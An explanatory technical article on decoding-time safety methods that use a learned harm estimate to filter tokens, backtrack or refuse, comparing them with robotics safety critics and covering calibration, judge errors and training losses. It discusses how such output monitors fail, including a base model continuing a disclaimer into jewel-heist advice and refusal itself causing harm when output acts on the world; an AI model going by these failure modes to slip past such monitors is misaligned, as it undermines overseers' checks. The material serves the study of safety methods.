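# Using estimates of future harm to steer or reject language-model output during generation

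## Text generation as a sequence of decisions, and the safety critic it borrows from robotics

Large language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In some safety methods, a second model reads the unfinished text and estimates how likely the finished response is to be harmful. The system then uses this estimate to make some next tokens less likely, forbid others, choose between longer continuations, or stop the response. These methods don't change the weights of the language model, known in the literature as the base model.

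Developers mostly make models safer through training, in particular reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's preferences between responses supply the reward. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) says that this training is costly and can reduce general capabilities, and that developers must repeat it whenever the objective or the base model changes. Another common safeguard is a classifier that checks a prompt or a response and blocks it when the risk looks too high, but it doesn't indicate what the model should write instead. Developers can estimate harm from unfinished text to try to act earlier and change less.

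Robotics researchers have used a closely related idea. To let robots learn by trial and error without breaking things, they trained "safety critics", functions that predict whether a proposed movement will lead to an accident, given the robot's situation. Much of the mathematics carries over to text, but some does not, so copying the robotics method unchanged will cause predictable problems.

### Next-token sampling as a decision process

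The base model takes the prompt and any response generated so far, together called the prefix s, and computes a probability π(a | s) for every token a in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and passes the longer prefix back to the model. This repeats until the program draws a special end-of-sequence token. Because each token is drawn at random, one prompt can lead to many different responses, some harmful and some not.

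Text generation can be described as a Markov decision process. Such a process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state), and a reward. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing actions. In text generation, the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, the transition appends the token to the prefix, and the base model is the policy. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future, which is true here because the prefix includes the whole history.

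In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) assign zero reward to every token until the end-of-sequence token, when they score the whole response. When the concern is harm, the score comes from a judge (a person, classifier or model) that labels the finished response harmful or safe. A response of three hundred tokens therefore gets a single label, which does not show which token choices made the response harmful.

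### The harm value and its averaging property

The harm value of a prefix is the true probability that the judge will label the finished response harmful if the base model continues from that prefix. Most papers use the safety value, which is one minus the harm value. Nobody can observe either value directly in the text, so a real system relies on a harm estimate, which is a trained model's guess at the harm value.

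The harm value is a forecast of future harm, not a judgment of the words so far. A prefix without one objectionable word can therefore have a high harm value if the prompt asks for something dangerous and the response has begun by agreeing. The harm value of a prefix also changes with the base model, because a different model would continue the prefix differently.

Write h(s) for the harm value of prefix s and h(s, a) for the harm value once token a has joined it. To continue from s, the base model must first draw some token a and then continue from the longer prefix. The law of total probability then gives

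h(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · h(s, a)

A prefix's harm value is the average of its successors' harm values, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Mudgal and colleagues state the same fact for rewards as a Bellman identity, the reinforcement learning term for an equation that relates a state's value to the values of the states after it. Einbinder and colleagues state it in terms of probability theory, where the safety value is a martingale under the base model, meaning that its expected next value equals its present one. Over a response, the harm value starts at the prompt's overall rate of harm, moves up and down with no average drift, and ends at 0 or 1 when the judge gives a label.

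For example, suppose that after some prefix the base model can choose only among four tokens, A, B, C and D.

| Token | Base probability | Harm value after the token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.2000 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0300 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0450 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.2825 |

The prefix's harm value is 0.2825 and its safety value is 0.7175. Of 10,000 responses that the base model might write from here, 2,825 are expected to be harmful: 2,000 through A, 450 through D, 300 through B and 75 through C. D is by far the most dangerous token, but A accounts for about 71 per cent of the harm because the base model picks it ten times as often. Most responses through A are still safe, so a system that forbade A would change 3,000 of the 7,175 responses that would have been safe anyway. Each of these changes is a false intervention. Tokens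 like A cause much of the difficulty in designing these systems.

The averaging property also means that sampling from the base model never lowers the harm value on average, whatever the prefix. To lower it, a system has to change the probabilities. KL divergence is the usual measure of this change. It is the average, weighted by the steered probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio between each token's steered and base probabilities. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the steered system puts more weight on tokens that the base model rated unlikely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A system that always chose B after the example prefix would have a divergence of ln(1/0.30), or about 1.20 nats. One that always chose C would have a lower harm value, 0.05 instead of 0.10, but a higher divergence, 1.90 nats.

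The expected divergences at each token add up over a whole response, and Mudgal and colleagues use the total as a proxy for damage to the model's other abilities. They focus on totals below 10, above which steered models show significant signs of overfitting to the reward. The proxy is rough because a change of spelling and a change of meaning can add the same number of nats.

### Constrained decision processes

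Lowering harm is trivial if nothing else matters, since a system that refuses every request does it. The standard way to write down the two aims together is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost to the reward. In the form that Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give, the problem is to find the policy that

maximises E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

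Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over possible runs under the policy, and d is the maximum acceptable cost. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. If the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, the run ends at the first unsafe state, and γ is 1, then the left side of the constraint is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. For text, the cost is nonzero only at the end of a response that the judge labels harmful, so the constraint limits the share of such responses.

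The alternative to limiting the probability of harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, so that training determines how the policy balances the two. People can debate a probability limit more easily, because the size of a penalty has no plain meaning. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) tuned such a penalty as a baseline, and the best value ranged from 20 to 3,000 across six simulated tasks.

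### Recovery RL, step by step

In reinforcement learning, a robot discovers good behaviour by trying different actions, some of which will cause collisions. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) proposed first training a safety critic in a setting where failures are tolerable, then using it to restrict what the robot tries later. Recovery RL keeps the critic and adds a second policy.

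The work begins with examples of failure. For the navigation tasks the researchers placed the robot at random points and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper must lift one block out of a group without toppling any of them, they collected 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of which contained a violation. From such records they trained the critic Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted probability of a future violation if the robot takes action a in state s. It obeys a recursive equation:

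Q(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) · γ · E[Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

If the robot is already in violation, cₜ is 1, so the second term vanishes and the value is 1. Otherwise, the value is the discounted average of the critic's value one step later. Training reduces the difference between the two sides of the equation on the recorded steps, so the high value at a collision propagates back to the movements that led to it. When γ is 1, the equation reduces to the earlier averaging property, and Q is the probability of an eventual violation.

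At each step, the task policy, which is trained only to maximize reward, proposes an action. If Q is at most a risk threshold ε, the robot carries out the action. If Q exceeds ε, a recovery policy trained only to minimize Q chooses the action for that step instead. The researchers tried two kinds of recovery policy, one that learns directly from the critic and one that plans ahead with a learned model of how the world responds.

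Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ between 0.5 and 0.85, depending on the task, and the threshold ε between 0.05 and 0.35. The meaning of a given threshold depends on γ. In their maze task γ was 0.5 and ε was 0.15, so a collision that is certain to happen in two steps scores 0.25 and triggers a recovery, while one that is certain to happen in three steps scores 0.125 and does not. The threshold of 0.15 therefore works more like a warning distance than an accepted 15 per cent chance of a crash. Raising γ lengthens the warning, but when the researchers raised it too far, the critic's high values covered so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

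When the recovery policy overrules an action, the task policy's training data pair the *proposed* action with what happened next, so that the task policy learns what its proposals lead to. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the block-lifting task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier safety methods, and with a learner that ignored constraints, on six simulated tasks: two open navigation tasks, a maze, a maze seen only through images, and block lifting with and without a moving obstacle. They scored each method by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. It scored 3 times higher on a physical robot, a da Vinci surgical research system that had to reach within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles, but that comparison covered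 only two other methods and three runs of each. The score is also sensitive to small differences when violations are rare, since a method with no violations scores twice as high as an equally successful one with a single violation. In the block-lifting tasks, the recovery policy that learned directly from the critic did much worse than the one that planned ahead.

The researchers' tally of the violations that still occurred is more useful for anyone building a text system. The recovery policy was already active in 95 to 98 per cent of violations in the block-lifting task without the moving obstacle, and in 83 to 86 per cent in the maze. In these cases the critic had flagged the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. The tally includes late warnings among these recovery failures. In the main physical experiment, the recovery policy was active in none of the violations,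 and the weak point was the critic. A builder therefore has to test both how well the critic predicts violations and how well the recovery policy prevents them.

### Matching the parts

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) draws on control theory to describe this kind of protection as a safety filter with three components: a monitor that scores proposed actions, a policy that takes over, and a rule for switching between them. Each component has a counterpart in text generation.

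| Robotics | Text generation |
|---|---|
| Safety critic | Harm estimate |
| Filtering of risky actions | Filtering of risky tokens |
| Recovery policy | Redrawing, backtracking or refusing |

The match is closest in the middle row. Srinivasan and colleagues set the probability of every action with Q above ε to zero and rescale the rest so that they again sum to one. Einbinder and colleagues do the same to tokens, keeping only those whose safety value is at least a threshold c:

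steered probability of a ∝ π(a | s) if h(s, a) ≤ 1 − c, and 0 otherwise

The limit 1 − c is the maximum allowed harm. Replacing h with Q and 1 − c with ε gives the rule used for the robot.

The analogy in the last row is looser, because a text system seldom has a separate policy trained to lead it out of trouble. Instead, it draws another token, returns to an earlier point, or declines to answer. A chat assistant can nearly always decline, usually without harm, but a moving robot has no equally safe option. Pandya and colleagues point out that a language model loses this option too when its output acts on the world. A model that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle causes the accident by refusing. In their simulated driving tests, a guardrail that stopped at the sign of danger had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation allowed it to end the run before the crash.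 It completed no more journeys than the unguarded models did.

The same tests show why the estimate has to concern the future. That guardrail's monitor was trained to predict only whether the next action would cause a failure. Pairing it with a recovery policy that performed well on its own barely improved the rate of safe journeys, because the alarm came too late for any action to help.

### Where text differs from robotics

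A robot's critic must estimate future harm without full knowledge of how the world will respond to the robot's actions. In text generation, appending a token to a prefix gives exactly one result, and all the randomness comes from the base model, whose probabilities the system can compute. Researchers can therefore estimate the harm value of any prefix by sampling a hundred completions from the base model and taking the fraction that the judge labels harmful. For the example prefix, the standard error would be about 0.045. Robotics researchers use simulators for this purpose, but a simulator may not match reality. Text generation avoids this problem because the sampled completions come from the base model itself. This advantage is lost when the text includes outside events, such as web search results or the user's next message, which are as unpredictable as a robot's surroundings.

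A system that generates text can also reject a passage and write another, and if no reader has seen the first, it loses only the computation used to produce it. In Recovery RL, by contrast, a violation ends the run, because a toppled block stays toppled and a damaged arm needs repair. Showing users each word as it is generated removes most of the ability to replace text, but holding text back for checking makes them wait.

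A disadvantage of text generation is the number of possible actions. A few numbers describe a robot's movement, and Recovery RL scores only the movement the task policy proposes. A language model chooses from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more, and the filtering rule above, taken literally, requires a harm estimate for each of them at every step. Most of those tokens will never have followed that prefix in any training data. Practical systems score only a few candidates sampled from the base model, which reduces computation and gives the estimator inputs more like its training data.

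The robotics critic and the harm value also differ in whose future behaviour they describe. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic on the behaviour of the whole system, including its recoveries. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that if the data come partly from a reckless policy, even a cautious action looks dangerous, because reckless ones followed it. The harm value, by contrast, is the risk when the unsteered base model writes the rest of the response. Token A's 0.40 is therefore the risk if steering were switched off immediately after A, and later steering may have prevented part of that harm. This definition makes the harm value easy to measure by sampling, but it somewhat overestimates the steered system's risk.

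It is still less pessimistic than it might look next to the control-theoretic version. Pandya and colleagues define a state as lost only if no action from there could avoid failure. Few prefixes are lost by that standard, because a capable writer can give most of them a harmless ending. Even after D, one in ten of the base model's own continuations is safe.

A base model with fixed weights cannot learn to avoid the continuations that the system rejects. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in robots, which get stuck at the edge of the danger zone when the task policy steers towards a target behind an obstacle and the recovery policy steers back. They add a reward that teaches the task policy to imitate the recovery policy. Recovery RL's relabelling also relies on a task policy that can learn, so neither method works with a fixed base model. If the model's probabilities favour a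 dangerous continuation, it will keep proposing that continuation after each rejection, and the system needs another way to stop the repetition.

Finally, harm is harder to define for text than for robots. In the block-lifting task, a violation occurs when any block tilts by 15 degrees or more, which a few lines of code can check. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that even for robots it is hard to specify in advance all the conditions that lead to failure, though a failure is easy to recognise once it has happened. The Recovery RL team had to train a neural network to detect collisions on the da Vinci robot, so learned judges are not unique to text. But a collision is a physical event that anyone watching the robot could confirm. No one can write down the set of harmful responses, and two careful readers may disagree about a finished response. A paragraph that would be harmful as instruction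 may be harmless as a quotation that the next paragraph refutes. A stricter judge would raise the 0.40 beside token A, even with the same prefix and base model.

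## Choosing a definition of harm and training the estimator

An estimator learns to predict verdicts on finished responses, so a builder first has to decide what those verdicts record and who gives them.

### What the label records

The simplest label is binary, which Einbinder and colleagues use. Averaging many binary labels gives a probability, which people can discuss and limit. But a binary label gives an insult the same weight as working instructions for building a weapon.

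A graded harm score, say from 0 to 1, preserves differences in severity. The estimator then predicts an average score, which combines severity with probability, so an estimate of 0.1 could mean a minor offence that is certain to occur or a one-in-ten chance of the worst outcome.

The scale of the score also matters, because averaging the logarithms of probabilities penalises an occasional terrible response much more heavily than averaging the probabilities themselves. Mudgal and colleagues used the logarithm of a classifier's probability as the reward in one experiment. Suppose that a prefix leads equally often to a response that the classifier gives a 0.99 probability of being acceptable and to one that it gives a probability of 0.01. The average probability is 0.50, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of about 0.10.

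A builder can also label several categories of harm and train an estimator for each, which allows a stricter limit on weapons than on rudeness. Mudgal and colleagues similarly used two rewards, one for helpful and harmless dialogue and one for length, and changed the balance between them during generation without retraining. Finding enough examples of each category is difficult. For HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, Einbinder and colleagues sampled 120,000 training responses. About 14 per cent of the responses in a separate sample were harmful. If the training responses had the same rate, roughly 16,800 would be harmful, and a category making up 2 per cent of those would have only 336 examples.

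Many public datasets record which of two responses a person preferred but don't rate each response separately. Developers usually fit these data with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Here r is a learned score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it. No particular score means "harmless", and a response can be preferred even when both are harmful. Developers can therefore use these scores to rank candidates, but not to estimate how often a response will be harmful.

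### The judge and its mistakes

Few teams can pay people to judge 120,000 responses, so they usually use a language model instead. Einbinder and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and instructed it to consider only the response, not the prompt. Under their instructions, a response is always unsafe if it contains an explicit slur, even one quoted as an example of what not to say, or a usable description of criminal tactics, even in advice on preventing crime.

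Under the slur rule, a slur is like a robot's collision, because nothing that comes later can change the verdict. The harm value is 1 from that token on, which is easy for an estimator to learn, but the system will then also suppress a content moderator's list of banned words. Some other verdicts are debatable. When a prompt asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town, the base model replied that this requires permission, then listed steps for people who have it, and the judge labelled the reply unsafe.

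The researchers revised the instructions by hand to bring the judge closer to human labels. On a balanced random sample of 280 examples they agreed with it on 256, or 91.4 per cent. They don't report how many of the 24 disagreements were false alarms and how many were misses, though the two have different effects. If the judge flags a share f of safe responses and misses a share m of harmful ones, then even an estimator with unlimited data learns

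f + (1 − f − m) · h(s)

instead of the harm value h(s). With both rates at 8.6 per cent, a harm value of 0.05 becomes 0.13 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.83. No prefix can score below 0.086, however innocent. Collecting more responses doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistakes on those.

When harm is rare, false alarms make up a larger share of the judge's "harmful" labels. Of 1,000 responses that include 100 harmful ones, this judge would correctly flag 91 and wrongly flag 77 of the other 900, so nearly half of its "harmful" labels would be wrong. But if the researchers' sample contained equal numbers of the judge's harmful and safe verdicts, and people disagreed equally often with each kind, only about 9 per cent of its "harmful" labels are wrong. A builder can find out by having people check a random sample of the judge's harmful verdicts and another of its safe ones.

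The formula also assumes that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly across topics. If the judge wrongly flags most medical answers, the estimator will learn to predict harm from medical prefixes, and the system will steer away from them.

Einbinder and colleagues used the same Llama judge to label the training data and to score the finished system. Harms that the judge misses are therefore absent from both the training labels and the results, and some of the measured improvement may come from avoiding text that the judge wrongly flags. Measuring how much would require scoring the system with a different judge, preferably a human.

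### Two ways to train on one label per response

The judge labels whole responses, but the estimator has to score every prefix. Mudgal and colleagues compare two ways to bridge this gap. They call one CD-FUDGE, after an earlier method by Kevin Yang and Dan Klein, and the other CD-Q. ("CD" stands for controlled decoding.)

CD-FUDGE copies the final label to every prefix of the response. With harm in place of reward, its loss for one response is

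½ Σₜ (ĥ(sₜ) − z)²

where sₜ is the prefix after t tokens, ĥ is the harm estimate, and z is 1 if the judge called the response harmful and 0 if not. Each label is a crude target, since a harmless opening gets a 1 whenever the response later turns bad. But squared error is smallest at the average. If 40 per cent of the base model's continuations from a prefix are harmful, the best single prediction for that prefix is 0.40, its harm value. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss is, on average, the gradient that training on the true values would give.

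The proof requires responses sampled from the base model. If a builder adds harmful examples because harm is rare, or uses text by other writers, the average labels shift and the estimator no longer predicts the harm expected when the base model continues the text. The labels are also noisy. At the example prefix from the previous section, with a harm value of 0.2825, a single label has a standard deviation of 0.45. All the prefixes of one response share its label, so a 300-token response does not provide 300 independent observations.

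CD-Q uses the averaging property instead. Its loss is

½ Σₜ (ĥ(sₜ) − vₜ)²

where vₜ = Σₐ π(a | sₜ) · ĥ(sₜ, a) while the response is unfinished, and vₜ = z at the end-of-sequence token. In other words, each prefix's estimate moves towards the average of the estimates one token later, and only the last one moves towards the judge's label. During each update, training treats vₜ as a fixed number, so that the earlier estimate moves towards the later ones and not the reverse. This is the recursion behind the Recovery RL critic, with one improvement. The robot has to rely on whichever next state it happened to record, whereas CD-Q can compute the average over next tokens exactly, because the base model supplies the probabilities.

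CD-Q can therefore learn from responses that the base model did not write, including deliberately collected harmful ones. It needs the base model's probabilities during training and an estimate for every possible next token. Its target has less random noise than CD-FUDGE's but can be biased, because it is built from the estimator's own estimates. If the estimator wrongly gives token A a harm of 0.20 instead of 0.40, the target for the example prefix falls from 0.2825 to 0.1825, and that error passes to the prefixes before it. CD-FUDGE's target would still be correct on average. In a long response, CD-Q also has to carry information from the label back through hundreds of steps.

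When the reward was the length of the response, CD-Q's predictions followed the true lengths closely and CD-FUDGE's were much noisier. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that this noise explains why CD-FUDGE did worse at choosing between blocks of text. The two methods were nearly equal on helpfulness and harmlessness. On 1,500 test pairs from the Anthropic data, CD-FUDGE picked the response that people preferred 62.9 per cent of the time and CD-Q 63.1 per cent. The reward model that supplied their training scores picked it 70.9 per cent of the time. These were finished responses, so the two estimators scored about eight points lower even though there was nothing to forecast. The researchers attribute this gap to noisy training data. If they are right, better labels would help more than switching between the losses.

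### A separate scorer or a small network on the base model

The estimator can be a separate language model that reads the prefix as text. Mudgal and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the small model they were steering. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, used the much smaller GPT-2 small, in which each token's internal representation doesn't depend on later tokens, so the estimator can reuse its earlier computation and process only the newest token. They also trained the estimator to predict the final score from every prefix, but they used existing annotated text. By the argument about CD-FUDGE, its predictions therefore reflect how the writers of that text would continue, not how the base model would.

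Scoring each candidate separately is still slow. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, built FaRMA, which scores every token in the vocabulary in one call. On a summarisation dataset, this cut the average time per response from 19.4 to 2.99 seconds.

The other option is to use what the base model has already computed. At each token the model produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far and that the model uses to compute the next-token probabilities. Einbinder and colleagues trained a three-layer network to turn this list (4,096 numbers for Mistral-7B) into one safety score. The network has about 34 million parameters, roughly half a per cent of the base model's. The system still has to run the base model on each candidate token to score it, but the accepted token would have needed that step anyway.

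For training they took 5,000 prompts from each dataset and sampled 24 responses per prompt for HH-RLHF, and 16 for two other safety datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Like CD-FUDGE, they gave every token in a response the same label. Since harmful responses were scarce, they replaced squared error with a focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already gets right. For harm estimate ĥ, the loss at each token is

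0.3 · ĥ · (−ln(1 − ĥ)) if the response was safe

0.7 · (1 − ĥ) · (−ln ĥ) if it was harmful

They then added 0.1 times the average squared change in the network's raw score (the number before its conversion to a probability) from one token to the next. This smoothness penalty discourages sudden changes in the estimate, and the researchers report that it improves calibration. But it can make steering harder, because the true harm value sometimes jumps, as it does from 0.28 to 0.90 when the base model picks token D. The penalty is larger for a sudden rise than for the same rise spread over several tokens, so the warning may be weakest at D, where the system can still choose another token.

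The hidden states carry information about the rest of the response. With its scores averaged over only the first quarter of each response, the network ranked a random safe response above a random harmful one about 95 per cent of the time on all three datasets. But the researchers used this network for every steering method they compared, so we can't tell from their results whether a separate scorer would do better.

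A separate scorer is easier to reuse than a network that reads Mistral's hidden states, which can't be used on another model. Mudgal and colleagues applied their CD-Q scorer to two other PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and it performed about as well as the strongest baseline. However, the test only required the scorer to choose among several candidates. The probability of future harm depends on the base model, so a scorer moved to a new model may still rank candidates well even though its probabilities are wrong.

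### Why a classifier of finished responses can fail on prefixes

Good classifiers of finished responses already exist, but nothing in their training makes their scores for unfinished responses, or prefixes, meaningful, as Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. If the loss depends only on the scores of complete responses, any prefix scores fit the data equally well. A model could achieve perfect training loss by giving 0 to every prefix and the correct score at the final token. A system guided by this model would generate ordinary base-model text until the last token.

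A less extreme failure, in which the classifier treats the prefix as if it were the whole response, is more likely in practice. In an example from Einbinder and colleagues, the prompt is a request for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. The response begins with a disclaimer of any support for illegal activity, followed by an offer to "certainly provide some". This would be harmless as a finished response but is dangerous as a prefix, and the base model continued it with advice on planning a heist. With steering, the model continued the same words with tips on appraising jewellery.

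Rashid and colleagues tested a remedy called PARGS. They cut the preferred and rejected responses to the same length, repeated this for many lengths, and trained the reward model to prefer the fragment from the preferred response. On summaries of Reddit posts, PARGS reached an average reward of 2.06 when it always took the highest-scoring token. ARGS, an earlier method that applies a full-response reward model to prefixes, scored 1.57, and unsteered sampling scored −0.11. The standard errors were about 0.2 for the two steering methods, so the gap between them is suggestive at best. PARGS scored 2.36 when it sampled tokens from the steered probabilities instead. On the Anthropic dialogues, among methods that write a single response and leave the base model's weights unchanged, PARGS led the next best by only 0.09, well within the error.

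ARGS's large lead over unsteered sampling suggests that full-response models learn something useful about prefixes, though part of the lead may come from always taking the top-scoring token. The theorem shows that a builder can't assume they learn this. A builder can check by comparing the classifier's scores on real prefixes with harm values measured by sampling.

The same group pointed out a flaw in this remedy a year later. Rashid and colleagues construct a dataset of three comparisons in which the best response shares its opening with two losing responses. PARGS then learns to prefer a different opening, because its preferences depend on how often each opening wins in the data. A harm estimator trained on a collection that someone has filled with harmful examples has the same problem, because it will reproduce the proportions of that collection.

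### Whose future the estimate describes

The harm value assumes that the base model finishes the response without steering, so even a perfect estimate may describe a future that never happens. Rashid and colleagues object that a score shouldn't depend on the model that the system is trying to improve. In their example, one prefix leads with equal probability to a response worth 6 or one worth −6, while another always leads to a response worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding prefers the second prefix, although only the first can lead to the response worth 6. FaRMA instead gives each prefix the score of its best next token. Applied at every step, this rule gives a prefix the score of its best possible ending.

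Labeling each prefix by its best possible ending makes sense for a system that will go on to find that ending. But a harm estimator trained this way would rate nearly every prefix safe, because most prefixes have some harmless ending.

The example prefix shows how much the choice matters. If the base model continues alone, the harm value is 0.2825. If the system applies a harm ceiling of 0.30 to the next token only, B and C remain and the risk is 0.083. If it always takes the safest next token, the risk is 0.05.

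Einbinder and colleagues prove that, from any prefix the filter has allowed, continuing with the filter is at least as safe as continuing without it, so harm values that assume an unfiltered future don't underestimate the harm. The proof assumes that the harm values are exact and that at least one token is always below the ceiling. It works backwards from the end of the response, where the filtered and unfiltered continuations are the same. One step earlier, the prefix's harm value is the average over its possible next tokens, and it is at or below the ceiling. The filter removes only tokens above the ceiling, so the average of the rest can't be higher.

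The proof doesn't cover the errors that a trained estimator makes. A system that favors tokens with low harm estimates will tend to choose ones whose estimates are too low. It will also write prefixes that the base model rarely writes, on which the estimator has had little training.

Recovery RL avoids part of this mismatch by training its critic on what the task policy and recovery policy do together. A developer could do the same for text by sampling responses from the steered system, labelling them and retraining the estimator. But the new estimator would change the steering, and so the responses, so the developer would have to repeat the process, and start over whenever the harm ceiling changed. Unsteered continuations are also the right basis for counting false interventions, which are changes to responses that the base model would have finished safely.

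### Overestimating risk on purpose

Robots face the same danger of trusting an estimate that is too low. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues responded by training a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. To the usual error in the critic's recursion they add the term

α · (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over actions the current policy would choose)

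Training makes this term small by raising the estimates for actions the policy favours and lowering them for actions in the records. These effects cancel where the policy favours the recorded actions, so the estimate rises for actions that the policy favours but the robot has rarely tried. With a large enough α, the critic's estimates are too high on average. The robot redraws any action whose estimate exceeds the limit.

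Neither Einbinder and colleagues nor Mudgal and colleagues add such a term for language models. The nearest counterpart is a side effect of the focal loss above. Squared error is smallest when the estimate equals the true probability, but this loss is not. Leaving out the smoothness penalty, a flexible network with unlimited data would settle on these estimates for the four example tokens:

| Token | Harm value | Estimate that minimises the focal loss |
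|---|---|---|
| C | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The tokens stay in the same order, so a system that only ranks candidates is unaffected. But a harm ceiling of 0.30, applied to the raw estimate, would reject B even though nine in ten of its continuations are safe. The extra caution also doesn't depend on how much the network has seen of similar prefixes, although creating that kind of dependence is the whole purpose of the robotics version. At D, the estimate is too low.

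Deliberately overestimating harm is less justified in text generation than in robotics, because a robot can't safely repeat an action to find out how risky it is. When the risk of a prefix is uncertain, a developer can measure it by sampling continuations and add the result to the training data.

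## Checking whether the harm estimates are calibrated

Every harm estimate is a number between 0 and 1, but it may not be an accurate probability. The focal loss, for example, leads to an estimate of 0.32 for token B instead of 0.10. Before setting a limit on the estimates, a developer should compare them with how often the base model goes on to write harmful text.

### Ranking and calibration

ROC-AUC, a standard measure for classifiers, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving every estimate leaves it unchanged.

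If an estimator is calibrated, its estimates match how often harm occurs, so 20% of the prefixes it scores at 0.20 lead to harmful responses. To draw a reliability curve, the developer groups prefixes by their estimates and plots the share that ended in harm against the average estimate in each group. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each estimate and its outcome, counting 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, so it depends on ranking as well as calibration. Lower values are better for both ECE and the Brier score.

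Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and compare two estimators:

| Estimates | ROC-AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 for every harmful response, 0.20 for every safe one | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.085 |
| 0.10 for every response | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.090 |

The first estimator ranks responses perfectly, but a harm ceiling of 0.35 would let all 100 harmful responses through, and a ceiling of 0.15 would reject every response. The second is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling harmful responses from harmless ones. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, so a developer needs both ROC-AUC and the reliability curve. Bad calibration is much easier to fix than bad ranking.

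Even an exact estimator gets imperfect Brier scores on unfinished text, because the same prefix can lead to harmful or harmless completions. The example prefix has a harm value of 0.2825, so an exact estimate has an expected Brier score of 0.2825 × 0.7175, or about 0.20. A mediocre score early in a response may therefore reflect the base model's randomness more than errors in the estimator.

### Measuring harm values by repeated continuation

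To check an estimator, a developer takes prompts not used in training, lets the base model answer them, and cuts the responses at several positions, for example after 5, 20, 80 and 320 tokens. The base model then finishes each prefix many times, with the same sampling settings as in normal use. The developer compares the estimate with the share of completions that the judge labels harmful. Some prefixes should come from the steered system, because its text differs from the base model's, but the unsteered base model should still finish them.

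The standard error of the measurement is √(h(1 − h)/n), where h is the harm value and n is the number of continuations. If h is 0.05, the standard error with 100 continuations is about 0.022, nearly half of h. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 requires 1,900 continuations per prefix.

A reliability curve takes less compute than repeated continuation because it only needs averages over groups. One continuation from each of 1,000 prefixes with harm values near 0.05 gives the group's average a standard error of about 0.007, and the base model's original responses already include those continuations. Continuing each prefix many times reveals errors that cancel out within a group. For example, if an estimator gives 0.10 to 200 prefixes, half with a harm value of 0 and half with 0.20, the reliability curve looks perfect although every estimate is wrong.

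*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured harm values with 16 continuations per prefix and compared them with values from 128. The root-mean-square difference was 0.071, and 3.6 per cent of prefixes moved across a cut-off between safe and unsafe. Sixteen continuations are enough for training, where errors average out over thousands of prefixes, but too few for measuring rare harms, because a prefix with a harm value of 0.05 will produce no harmful continuation among 16 about 44 per cent of the time.

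These measurements also depend on the judge, so an estimator can be well calibrated against one judge and badly calibrated against another. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5 flagged 41 per cent of the PKU-SafeRLHF responses that are labelled safe in the dataset. With GPT-5 as the judge, a prefix whose continuations are all safe by those labels could have a measured harm rate of about 0.4. A small judge that the researchers trained flagged 5.8 per cent of the responses labelled safe, perhaps partly because it had learned the dataset's standard for harm.

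The Recovery RL critic would fail this comparison by design, because its discounted values match no observed frequency of collisions.

### A check that needs no labels

The averaging property lets us test the estimates without labels, a judge or any continuations, because a prefix's estimate should equal the weighted average of the estimates one token later. In the four-token example, the focal-loss estimates for A, B, C and D are 0.56, 0.32, 0.24 and 0.85, and their weighted average is 0.45. The same loss would give the prefix an estimate of 0.49. The gap of about 0.03 shows that there is an error in the estimates.

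Small gaps matter because they accumulate. The error in the first estimate of a response equals the expected sum of the gaps at all later tokens, plus the average mismatch between the last estimate and the judge's verdict. A gap of 0.001 that always has the same sign adds up to 0.3 over 300 tokens.

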